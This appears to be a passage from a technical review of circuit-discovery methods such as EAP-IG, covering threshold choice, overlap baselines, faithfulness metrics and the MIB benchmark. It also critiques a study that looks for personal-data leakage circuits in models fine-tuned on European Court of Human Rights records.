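GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so a 95% cut keeps about 1,625 and a 99% cut about 325. These numbers assume the percentile is computed over every edge in the model, but the algorithm computes it over the edges of an "extracted circuit". If that circuit had already been narrowed to 5% of the model's edges, a 95% cut would leave only about 81.

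A percentile cut keeps a fixed fraction of the edges it starts from, whatever their scores. It would return 1,625 edges for a model that had memorised every name in the court records, for one that had memorised none, and for a list of random numbers. As a comparison, Wang and colleagues ran their procedure on a model with random weights and got circuits from it too. These circuits changed more than the trained model's when the researchers altered some of the prompts, but a percentile cut alone doesn't reveal that difference.

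### How much overlap to expect by chance

Even if the cuts always return a circuit, the overlap between circuits might still be informative, because random sets of edges should have little in common. An edge has a 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, chance of being in both of two random 5% sets, so two such sets from GPT-2 small share about 81 edges. Together they contain about 3,169 different edges, so their Jaccard overlap is 81/3,169, or 2.6%. Three random 5% sets share only about four edges, and three random 1% sets usually share none.

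Jaccard overlaps are lower than most people would expect because the union counts shared edges once but includes the unshared edges from both sets. If two sets of equal size have a Jaccard overlap of J, each shares 2J/(1 + J) of its edges with the other. One overlap that Hughes and colleagues report for GPT-2 small is 39%, so 56% of each set is shared. With 1,625 edges per set, that is about 910 edges, or 11 times as many as expected by chance.

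Node overlaps need a different baseline. Every node in GPT-2 small has at least 157 edges, so a random 5% of the edges would include several from almost every node, and two such sets would have a node overlap close to 100%. Real selections are concentrated in fewer nodes, but a high node overlap between large circuits is still weak evidence that the circuits are similar.

Hanna and colleagues test whether an overlap is larger than chance with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Suppose a network has N edges and one circuit contains K of them. If the other circuit were a random choice of n edges, the probability of sharing exactly k would be

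P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up the probabilities for the observed overlap and everything above it gives the p-value. In a network of ten edges with two circuits of three edges each, there are 120 possible choices for the second circuit. Of these, 21 share two edges with the first and one shares all three, so the probability of sharing at least two is 22/120, or 18%.

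This test is easy to pass in a network the size of GPT-2 small. Two sets that each contain 5% of the edges need to share only slightly more than 100 edges, a Jaccard overlap of about 3.3%, to give a p-value below 0.01.

The test also treats the edges as independent, but the EAP-IG scores of all edges out of a node depend on the same activation difference. If a head's output changes a lot both when a name changes and when a location does, many of its edges can score highly for both. A few such heads could produce hundreds of shared edges.

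Circuits for quite different tasks overlap more than they would by chance. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for tasks such as choosing a pronoun, completing a year and naming a country from its capital. The edge overlaps were often only 5–15%, but nearly all were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues found that 357 of the top 1,000 edges for addition and subtraction were also in the top 1,000 for multiplication and division. Their main model has roughly 230,000 edges, so chance would give about four. Those tasks are related, but the result still shows that beating a random selection means little.

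A more useful baseline would be a circuit for impersonal information in the same court records, such as the number of a cited article. If that circuit overlapped with the name circuit as much as the location circuit does, the overlap would have nothing to do with personal data.

Low overlap between circuits is also hard to interpret. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted circuits for a copying task from prompts with common words and prompts with rare words. The circuits contained different edges but worked about equally well on each other's prompts.

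### What would justify a threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to build circuits of many sizes and see how faithfulness changes. Elimadi did this for a copy of GPT-2 small that he had trained further on web text, using the indirect-object task and the top-n rule:

| Edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 |
| 256 | 0.32 |
| 512 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 |
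| 8,000 | 0.91 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 |

The curve rises steeply up to about 1,000 edges and then flattens, so a circuit of around that size is a reasonable choice. A 95% cut would fall on the flat part, while a 99% cut would fall on the steep part, where the circuit is missing much of the behaviour. But 1,000 edges is not a natural boundary, because reaching 0.95 takes up to 16,000 edges, about half of the network. Elimadi trained another version of the same model to withstand small disturbances to its embeddings, and that version reached 0.95 with 2,000 edges. A fixed percentile therefore cannot suit every model, even among models with the same number of edges.

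The curve is informative only if the test keeps exactly the selected edges. Some studies keep all of a node's outgoing edges if at least one of them was selected. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Faithfulness also measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, not whether the model's answers are correct. Before fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues' model solved only 16% of number-sequence problems, yet its circuit for the task was more than 80% faithful. So a good faithfulness curve for the court records would not show that the model had memorised any names.

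The other way to justify a threshold is to measure the scores edges get when there is no circuit to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for how many would pass by chance. The paper recommends repeating an interpretability analysis on a network with random weights and comparing the results. For circuits, the scores from many random networks would form a null distribution. A researcher would keep only the edges whose scores were unlikely under that distribution, so the circuit could be empty, which a percentile cut does not allow.

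The threshold needs a correction for multiple comparisons. Without one, an fMRI study found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so if each has a 1% chance of passing the threshold by luck, about 325 will pass, which is as many as remain after removing 99% of the edges.

Nikankin and colleagues use a related filter that rescores the edges on ten resamples of the data and keeps those whose average score is clearly positive or negative. This deals with noise from the choice of prompts, but an edge can score consistently for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Their confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they divide the spread between resamples by the square root of ten when that spread already measures the uncertainty of the average.

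*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating a random network is a weak test, since any trained model has structure that a random one lacks. It suggests other comparisons, including partly trained versions of the same model. For the court records, an obvious choice is the model before fine-tuning. If an edge scores just as highly there, its score cannot come from names that the model saw only in the records. Researchers could also score the fine-tuned model on similar sentences about people who do not appear in its training text. Edges that also score highly for those people are probably part of how the model handles names in general.

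## Tests of the method on simple language tasks

Hanna and colleagues first tested EAP-IG on six tasks that GPT-2 small can do. Each has between 190 and 2,000 prompt pairs of the following kind:

| Task | Clean prompt | Expected answer | Change in the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "… John gave a bottle of milk to" | "Mary" | second "John" becomes a third name |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | "she" | "nurse" becomes "man" |
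| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | any number above 41 | 1741 becomes 1701 |
| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" | "Albania" | another capital |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" or another plural verb | "keys" becomes "key" |
| Category | "diamonds, and other" | "gems" or "gemstones" | an item from another category |

The tests scored every edge with EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching, then used greedy search to build circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges. If none of these circuits reached the target faithfulness of at least 0.85, the tests included circuits of up to 2,000 edges.

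The exact circuits show how well EAP and EAP-IG would do with no approximation error. They are not the best possible circuits, because exact patching measures the effect of each edge separately, while a faithfulness test corrupts thousands of edges at once.

### Results by task

EAP and EAP-IG did less well on the indirect-object task. Their circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while those from exact patching quickly passed 0.8. This gap appeared with logit difference as the metric but not with KL divergence. It may also depend on other details of the setup. Elimadi's EAP-IG circuits for the same task reached 0.87 at 1,000 edges, but he used a further-trained copy of the model and corrupted the prompts by swapping the two names instead of introducing a third.

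On gender bias, EAP and EAP-IG trailed exact patching only in circuits of up to 500 edges, and both got above 0.8. EAP-IG had an advantage over EAP on the other four tasks:

- **Greater-Than.** EAP-IG led by about 0.1 in small circuits.
- **Capitals.** It led by at least 0.2 at every size.
- **Subject-verb agreement.** EAP's circuits had no faithfulness at all until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because of the underrated edge into the first MLP layer. EAP-IG gave that edge a high score.
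- **Categories.** At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence produced a fully faithful circuit, while EAP's was only about halfway there.

Exact patching did not produce a fully faithful circuit for the category task. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the EAP-IG circuit may have scored so well on this task partly because it left out heads that make the right answer less likely.

They repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion). They used only 100 prompts per task and left out exact patching to save computation. Where the two methods differed noticeably, EAP-IG was again more faithful. EAP's complete failure on subject-verb agreement did not recur, but they did not test very small circuits in these models.

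These results are good evidence that EAP-IG improves on EAP, but not that it can replace exact patching, given its results on the indirect object task.

### Why better scores do not mean a better ranking

On every task, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching effects, and EAP scores had a lower correlation. But when Hanna and colleagues ranked all the edges by absolute score, EAP's ranking was closer to the ranking from exact patching.

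The two comparisons give different weight to unimportant edges. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation depends mostly on the few edges with large effects. The Kendall correlation, which they used for the rankings, counts how many pairs of edges are in the right order, so a pair of nearly irrelevant edges counts as much as the top two. An invented example with five edges shows how the results can diverge:

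| Edge | Exact effect | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Method A's estimates have a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the exact effects, but it orders only seven of the ten pairs correctly. Method B orders nine correctly, but its correlation is 0.48 and it ranks the wrong edge as most important. Method A is the better choice for finding a small circuit.

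EAP-IG's list of top edges generally overlapped more than EAP's with the list from exact patching, but only up to about 50 edges. A percentile cut that keeps hundreds of edges takes most of them from beyond that point, where EAP-IG has no clear advantage.

### Overlap with a known circuit

Researchers can also judge a method by checking whether it recovers a circuit already worked out by hand. Hanna and colleagues found the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the known indirect-object circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, and that of the equivalent Greater-Than circuit was 51%.

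A circuit can include nearly all the right heads but lack an edge that one of them depends on. On subject-verb agreement, EAP circuits of about 250 edges overlapped more with the exact-patching circuits than EAP-IG circuits did, but they lacked the crucial edge into the first MLP layer and performed far worse.

Node overlap is also a limited guide to how well one task's circuit works on another task. Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks, adding two variants of Greater-Than and a version of the capitals task that asks for the capital instead of the country. Circuits with more nodes in common generally did better on each other's tasks, with a correlation of 0.86. But the category and capital circuits had a node overlap of 0.58, and the category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals while the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. Jaccard overlap is the same in both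 directions, so it cannot predict such a difference. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it on other tasks.

A high overlap between the circuits for names and locations would therefore not show that the model retrieves both in the same way. A more direct test would be to run the name circuit on the location prompts and the location circuit on the name prompts.

A method can also produce faithful circuits without giving high scores to the known heads. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared six methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small using their software library, CircuitKIT. One method, CD-T, splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows the relevant part through the network. Its circuit had a faithfulness of 0.89, but its 15 highest-scoring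 nodes included none of the 15 known heads, while EAP-IG's top 15 included nine. CD-T's two results may be compatible, because the faithfulness test kept about 70% of the model's nodes, which could include many of the known heads.

### The MIB benchmark

Hughes and colleagues cite the MIB benchmark as their reason for using EAP-IG on the court records. Mueller and colleagues built it to compare methods on the same prompts and models. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing two-digit arithmetic, answering multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and answering school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark includes only the 11 combinations of model and task (counting easy and hard science questions separately) in which the model is right at least 75% of the time.

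MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that results don't depend on one threshold. It then plots faithfulness against circuit size and computes the two areas that Nikankin and colleagues used. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, where higher is better, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better. Circuits that outperform the full model improve CPR but worsen CMD.

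Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG performs best on average on both metrics. Its lead on CMD is narrow, with an average of 0.068 over the 11 combinations, compared with 0.075 for EAP and 0.72 for random circuits. EAP would be slightly ahead without one combination, indirect objects in Qwen-2.5, where it scores 0.15 and EAP-IG scores 0.02.

EAP-IG's lead on CPR is much clearer. It beats EAP in all 11 combinations in the results compiled in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). CPR also seems closer to what Hughes and colleagues need, since they want to find edges that promote leakage. But a high CPR can come largely from overshooting. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that overshooting accounted for most of the CPR lead of a newer method, Matryoshka Attribution.

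Both summary scores also give little weight to small circuits. The area is calculated over the share of edges, so circuits with 10% to 100% of the edges account for about 90% of it, and those with up to 5% account for about 5%. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 2% and a perfect 1 from 5% upwards would have a CMD of 0.034, close to EAP-IG's actual CMD of 0.03 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence that a circuit with 1% of the edges is faithful.

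Circuits made of whole nodes, such as attention heads, did much worse than circuits made of edges. With gradients averaged over blends, the node version had a CMD of 0.27 on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, against 0.03 for the edge version. Part of the reason is that MIB counts a node as all its outgoing edges, so each head adds many edges to the circuit's size.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to solve the indirect-object task with a circuit they had specified in advance. They measured how often an edge from that circuit scored higher than an edge outside it; guessing would score 0.5. EAP-IG scored 0.71, slightly below EAP's 0.73, while the slower version that blends activations scored 0.81. Exact patching scored only 0.28. The researchers suggest this may be because they ran it on fewer examples, but also note that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens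 when many edges change together.

Later work has improved on EAP-IG in some cases without clearly replacing it. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner in a 2025 competition in which three teams submitted eight methods. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to prune. This raised the CPR for indirect objects in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43 but left the CMD at 0.03. Nikankin and colleagues' improved edge selection slightly reduced the CMD in several cases but raised it from 0.14 to 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1.

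EAP-IG was still a common baseline in 2026. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CMDs of 0.01 to 0.05 for it on indirect object, subject-verb agreement and multiple-choice tasks. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses it to study whether circuits explain a model's errors as well as its correct answers.

### Patching or zeroing the rest of the model

All the faithfulness scores so far come from tests that replace the values of edges outside the circuit with values from a corrupted prompt. A harsher test sets everything outside the circuit to zero. Seth and colleagues ran both tests on EAP-IG circuits in six models. They selected whole nodes and kept about 70% of them, so their circuits are far larger than those of Hanna and colleagues.

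| Model | Indirect object: patched | Indirect object: zeroed | Greater-Than: patched | Greater-Than: zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The patched scores are all above 0.9, but the zeroed scores range from 0.24 to 1.00. One reason is that patching preserves whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the computation that makes a name likely. Zeroing removes that too, and a circuit that lacks it will fail.

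A low score after zeroing is hard to interpret. Zero may be far from any value a node normally outputs, so later layers receive inputs unlike those they had in training. The model can then perform badly even if the zeroed nodes were unimportant, which is why Hanna and colleagues used corrupted values.

Another option is to replace each value with its average over many prompts. Hanna and colleagues expected this to give results similar to patching. But when Mueller and colleagues used averages to find the circuits and corrupted values to test them, EAP's CMD for indirect objects in GPT-2 small rose from 0.03 to 0.29. Mueller and colleagues had expected circuits to do better when the search and the test used the same kind of replacement.

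The choice of test can also change which method looks best. When Seth and colleagues patched the other nodes in GPT-2 small, EAP and EAP-IG both scored 1.00 on the indirect object task, and CD-T scored lower. When they set those nodes to zero instead, CD-T scored 1.00, EAP 0.88 and EAP-IG 0.70.

In one case, zeroing reversed the behaviour. Seth and colleagues found a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. The circuit recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests under patching but scored −2.61 after zeroing. By their measure, the circuit alone favoured complying with harmful requests more strongly than the full model favoured complying with harmless ones.

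High faithfulness under patching is also a poor guide to how well a model performs after components are removed. Seth and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested it on yes-or-no questions. The model kept 87% of its original accuracy when they used EAP scores, 57% when they used EAP-IG scores, and 52% when they removed components at random. Across ten ways of choosing what to remove, higher faithfulness under patching was associated with lower accuracy after removal, although this result comes from only one model and one task.

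### The comparison with EAP-GP

A September 2026 comparison by Elimadi contradicts the finding of Zhang and colleagues that EAP-GP, their curved-path method, produces more faithful circuits than EAP-IG. He tested both methods on his ordinary and disturbance-resistant versions of GPT-2 small. For the indirect-object task, he calculated the area under the faithfulness curve with circuit size on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight than MIB does. EAP-IG scored 0.87 and 0.60 on the two models, while EAP-GP scored −0.97 and −0.70. EAP-IG also did better on Greater-Than. Greedy selection, used instead of the top-n rule, increased the gap between the methods on the indirect-object task.

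These results may not reflect EAP-GP itself. Elimadi found no public code for the method and wrote his own version, which computes one path at the input and reuses it for every edge. He could not rule out a bug, and he drew no general conclusion about EAP-GP.

Seth and colleagues found mixed results for EAP-GP. In GPT-2 small, it matched EAP-IG's perfect score under patching and placed ten known heads in its top 15, compared with nine for EAP-IG, but it scored only 0.22 after zeroing. The model kept 93% of its accuracy when pruned using EAP-GP scores. There is not yet a strong reason to prefer either method for personal data.

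### How these tasks differ from recalling personal data

Almost all the prompts in these tests follow short templates, and the answer is usually a single word, number or letter. Mueller and colleagues chose only names that every model represents as one token. Venkatesh (2026) also kept to one-token answers in *Architecture, Not Scale*, which studies factual recall by disabling attention heads. He wrote his own set of 493 facts because longer answers complicate the analysis. An address such as "14 Linden Street" takes several tokens, and the edges that help the model produce "14" may differ from those that help it produce "Linden".

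None of the tasks requires the model to recall a memorised personal detail. In the indirect-object task and the multiple-choice questions about colours, the model can find the answer in the prompt. The capital and category tasks are closer to recalling personal data, because the model has to supply something it learned in training. But a fact such as Albania's capital appears in many documents, while a private address may appear in only one.

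The models also do these tasks fairly reliably, partly because MIB leaves out models that do a task badly, and Hanna and colleagues dropped category prompts on which GPT-2 small had little preference for the right answer. A model's preference for a memorised detail may be much weaker, which would make faithfulness harder to measure because the formula divides by the difference between the clean and corrupted metrics. If these metrics are 0.10 and 0.02, a change of 0.04 in the circuit's metric changes its faithfulness by 0.5. In the indirect-object task, where the metrics are 3.80 and 0.03, the same change alters faithfulness by 0.01.

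## Circuits found for personal data in models fine-tuned on court records

Hughes and colleagues applied EAP-IG to models whose training text contained personal details, and theirs appears to be the only study so far to do so. The closest other work, *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026), selects attention heads whose output shows whether a privacy policy allows the model to disclose something, and keeps the best 30 in Qwen2.5-7B. Those heads relate to the decision to disclose and may be unrelated to memorised training text.

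### The records and the prompts

The study covers six models: GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned each for four passes over cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the source Lukas and colleagues had used. The collection has 118,161 training texts and 26,258 development texts, averaging 70 words.

Flair, an automatic tagger that is about 86% accurate, marked 63,685 names, 2,089 locations and 9,921 items of "race" as personal data. The "race" label is misleading because it stands for the tagger's NORP category, which covers words for nationalities and religious or political groups, such as "Turkish", "Orthodox" and "communist". In a court judgment such words often do not refer to an individual, as in "the Turkish Government", so many of these items may not be personal data.

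For each type, the researchers took 1,000 passages that contained a tagged detail and replaced the detail with another of the same type from Faker, a software library that generates fake names and places. The published examples are short: "Mr. John Smith vs. The State", the arrest in Berlin and the case of the Romanian national. The selection rule requires only that a passage contain a detail of the right type, not that the model be able to reproduce it.

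### Faithful circuits in models that leak little

To measure leakage, the researchers generated 10,000 texts of 256 tokens from each model with an empty prompt. That makes about 2.6 million tokens, although they give the total as roughly four million. Precision ranged from 38% for GPT-2 small to 60% for Llama-3.2-1B. Recall ranged from 2.9% for Llama to 10.9% for GPT-2 large.

Faithfulness was above 75% for every model and every type of personal data. Hughes and colleagues conclude that they can reliably identify the circuits for leakage, and note that their scores are similar to those Wang and colleagues reported for arithmetic.

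The two studies define faithfulness differently, though. In the court-record study, Hughes and colleagues use a scale on which the corrupted model scores 0. In the arithmetic study, Wang and colleagues divide the gap between the circuit and the full model by the full model's performance and subtract the result from 1. If the metric is 10 for the full model, 9 for the circuit and 6 for the full model on corrupted prompts, the circuit's faithfulness is (9 − 6)/(10 − 6), or 75%, by the first method and 1 − 1/10, or 90%, by the second. An empty circuit would score 0% by the first and 60% by the second. A score of 75% therefore indicates a more faithful circuit in the court-record study than in the arithmetic one, and the similarity of the two studies' scores is little evidence that their circuits are equally faithful.

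A bigger problem is that faithfulness stayed high whether a model leaked 3% or 11% of the personal data. If the 1,000 passages were typical, the leakage test would have drawn out only about 54 of the details in GPT-2 small's prompts and about 109 of those in GPT-2 large's. The true number of memorised details could be higher, because a passage from the records is a much better cue than an empty prompt. But the way the passages were selected doesn't ensure that most of the details were memorised, so a circuit could be 75% faithful on the whole set while doing badly on the memorised part.

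The leakage test and the circuit search also cover different details. To count only what the models learned from the court records, the researchers generated 13 million tokens from each model before fine-tuning and ignored any detail that appeared in that text. A sample that large almost certainly contains "Berlin" and "Romanian". The leakage figures would then exclude both, while the circuit search uses them as examples of leaked data.

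### Overlap between names, locations and "race"

Hughes and colleagues compared the high-scoring nodes and edges for each pair of types. Their table gives these Jaccard overlaps, with nodes before the slash and edges after it:

| Model | Name and location | Name and "race" | Location and "race" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 79% / 39% | 88% / 48% | 77% / 38% |
| GPT-2 medium | 66% / 23% | 71% / 26% | 72% / 24% |
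| GPT-2 large | 70% / 30% | 69% / 24% | 65% / 24% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62% / 50% | 61% / 41% | 54% / 41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 87% / 25% | 87% / 24% | 96% / 49% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% / 44% | 82% / 40% | 84% / 40% |

The text of the paper doesn't quite match the table. For GPT-2 small, the text gives an edge overlap of 48.3% between names and locations and 38.8% between names and "race", but the table has these two figures swapped. The text also gives the edge overlap in Qwen3-1.7B as about 25%, although one of that model's three pairs is at 49%. So it is unclear which two types overlap most in GPT-2 small, but the overall range is the same either way.

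Hughes and colleagues describe the edge overlap as low and take it as a sign that each type of personal data has its own pathways. They take the higher node overlap as a sign that these pathways run through shared attention patterns. They also suggest that larger models have more specialised circuits.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) provide a useful comparison for judging whether 23–50% is low. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, they used EAP-IG to build separate circuits for variants of the same task, such as indirect-object sentences with two people and with three, and compared the top 5% of edges.

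| Circuits compared | Edge overlap (Jaccard) |
|---|---|
| Two random sets of 5% of GPT-2 small's edges | 2.6% |
| Different simple tasks (Hanna and colleagues) | often 5–15% |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division (Wang and colleagues) | 22% |
| Types of personal data (Hughes and colleagues) | 23–50% |
| Variants of one task (Rai and colleagues) | medians of 45–55% |

These comparisons are rough because the circuits differ in size and come from different models, but the personal-data circuits seem to have more in common than circuits for different tasks usually do. In some models, they seem to overlap nearly as much as circuits for variants of a single task. An overlap of 50% means that each circuit shares two-thirds of its edges with the other, so they are hard to describe as separate pathways. The overlap may come from edges that handle legal prose, since all three sets of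 prompts come from the same court records.

Overlap is also a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same job. Rai and colleagues tested 136 pairs of variants by running each circuit on the other's prompts. In 43 pairs both circuits worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. The median edge overlap was 54% for pairs where both worked and 55% for pairs where only one did.

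The suggestion about larger models has mixed support. In the GPT-2 family, average edge overlap falls from 42% in the small model to 24% in the medium one, but is 26% in the large one. From the smaller Qwen3 model to the larger, overlap falls sharply for two pairs, but the overlap between locations and "race" rises from 41% to 49%. Two model families are too few to establish a trend.

Circuits for unrelated tasks can also have high node overlaps. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used EAP-IG to select nodes for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They kept the top 10% of nodes for each prompt and defined a task's circuit as the nodes that appeared for at least half the prompts. Circuits for two different tasks had an average node overlap of 56% across five models. Seventeen of the 18 node overlaps for personal data are higher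 than that, though larger circuits could explain some of the difference.

Li and Subramani then tested whether a circuit was specific to its task by setting its nodes to zero. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Both removals lowered accuracy substantially, and for most tasks the circuit mattered more than a random set of nodes of the same size and type. The nodes were important for nearly every task, not just the one whose circuit they belonged to.

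This is relevant to the method of Hughes and colleagues, who remove only the edges that score highly for all three types. Li and Subramani examined the equivalent set for their six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, a larger relative of one of the court-record models. It contained 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One head gave 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text marker as to the rest of the prompt, a common pattern in heads that have no useful function on a given input. The other two attended to relevant words whatever the task.

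### The attention heads that stand out

Hughes and colleagues also averaged the EAP-IG scores for each attention head over the circuits for all types of personal data. The pattern differs from model to model:

- **GPT-2 medium.** High scores are spread over many heads, most noticeably in layers 14–16.
- **Llama-3.2-1B.** A few heads have very high scores. Most are in later layers, and layer 9 also stands out.
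- **Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B.** Layer 0 scores highly in both models, and so does head 9 of layer 11.

The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the striking match between the two Qwen3 models does not point to a shared way of storing names from the court records. Swapping two heads along with all their weights leaves a model's output unchanged, so there is no reason for the same function to end up in head 9 of two separately trained models. The match could be a coincidence, or it could come from something the models shared before fine-tuning. Running the same analysis on the original Qwen3 models would show whether the head already stood out there.

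The high scores in layer 0 may simply reflect the change in input. Swapping "Romanian" for "Turkish" changes the embedding, and layer 0 is the first to process it. Its outputs at that position therefore differ between the two prompts regardless of what the model has memorised about the person, and the size of that difference is one of the two factors in the score.

The charts leave out the MLP layers. Hughes and colleagues describe nodes as individual attention heads, whereas the method of Hanna and colleagues scores both heads and MLP layers. Either the search excluded MLP layers and could not have found any role for them, or it included them and the charts show only part of the result. The omission matters because MLP layers often score highly under EAP-IG. Li and Subramani found that MLP layers were about 4% of the nodes in Llama-3.2-3B but as much as 41% of a circuit. In their two Gemma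 2 models, MLP layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits.

A chart of attention heads can show which heads score higher than others, but it can't support the claim that leakage depends more on attention heads than on MLP layers. The large number of edges that end in heads doesn't support that claim either.

### What a swapped detail can reveal

In all three published examples, the prompt already contains the personal detail, and the swap replaces that detail. It is therefore hard to see how the test could measure recall.

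A language model processes text from left to right, so changing one word cannot affect anything before it. For example, if "Berlin" is changed to "New York" in "The appellant was arrested in Berlin", the model's prediction for the word after "in" stays the same, because in both versions it is based only on "The appellant was arrested in".

The EAP-IG formula also gives every edge a score of exactly 0 if the prompts have the same length and the loss measures the prediction of the swapped word. Before the swapped word, the clean and corrupted activations are identical, so their difference is zero. From the swapped word onwards, the gradient is zero, because a prediction made before a word does not depend on it. The clean and corrupted metrics are also equal, so the faithfulness formula would divide by zero. If their prompts resemble the published examples, the scores that Hughes and colleagues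 report must therefore come from some other prediction.

They do not state which loss they used or at which position they measured it. There are several possibilities, and each would give the circuit a different meaning:

- **A later part of the same detail.** The model sees "John" and has to predict "Smith". This could involve memory, but it could also reflect the fact that Smith is a common surname. A place that is a single token, such as Berlin, has no later part.
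- **A later mention of the same detail.** The passage gives the applicant's nationality and then refers to it again. The model can copy the answer from the prompt, much as it does in the indirect-object task.
- **Whatever comes next.** After "Romanian national", the model might expect a mention of Bucharest, and after "Turkish national" one of Ankara. The circuit would then show how a nationality influences the rest of the text.

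None of these is a clean test of whether the model recalls a private detail from its training text. A better pair of prompts would differ in the cue and leave the model to supply the detail. The clean prompt could be "Maria Keller lives at", with her address as the right answer, and the corrupted prompt could name someone else. Similarly, in the capitals task of Hanna and colleagues, the city changes and the model has to supply the country.

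Swaps that change the number of tokens, such as Berlin to New York, cause another problem. A randomly generated name may also be much longer or shorter than the one it replaces. If the program adds padding at the end of the shorter prompt, every word after the swap is misaligned by one or more positions. EAP-IG then subtracts the activations for one word from those for a different word, and a high score may reflect the misalignment. Hughes and colleagues do not say how they handled this. They could have avoided it by choosing replacements with the same number of tokens.

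Faker generates American-style names by default, while the applicants in the court's cases come from all over Europe. If the researchers kept this default, many swaps would replace a Turkish or Polish name with an American one, and the scores would partly measure how the model responds to a change of language or nationality.

### Memorised names and names in general

Even with a well-chosen position and matching token counts, the pairs compare one name with another rather than a memorised name with one that the model hasn't memorised. A head that carries any name forward to the end of the sentence would have different outputs for "John Smith" and the replacement, and those outputs would affect later predictions about that person. EAP-IG would therefore give the head a high score whether or not either name was in the training text.

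The two names in each pair differ in how familiar they are to the model, because the original comes from the training text and the replacement probably doesn't, at least not in the same passage. But they also differ in spelling, length, frequency and apparent origin. The score for an edge reflects all these differences at once, and averaging over 1,000 passages does not separate them.

*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) applies EAP-IG to a contrast much closer to the one needed here. Its clean examples continue the memorised text, and its corrupted examples follow the same context with a token that departs from that text. A version for personal data would compare the recorded detail with the alternative the model rates most probable after the same passage.

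A high faithfulness score does not rule out a mixture of mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues showed by combining two unrelated tasks in one dataset. One was addition, and the other was to say which object was in a given box after reading a list of boxes and their contents. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept 5% of the edges:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
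|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit failed on the other task's prompts, so the model seems to do the two tasks in different ways. Yet the mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

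The court-record passages are probably a mixture too. Some names may be memorised, others may be common enough to guess, and others may appear earlier in the passage. A circuit could be faithful across the set as a whole even if recall of the memorised names depended on only a small part of the circuit, or on edges outside it.

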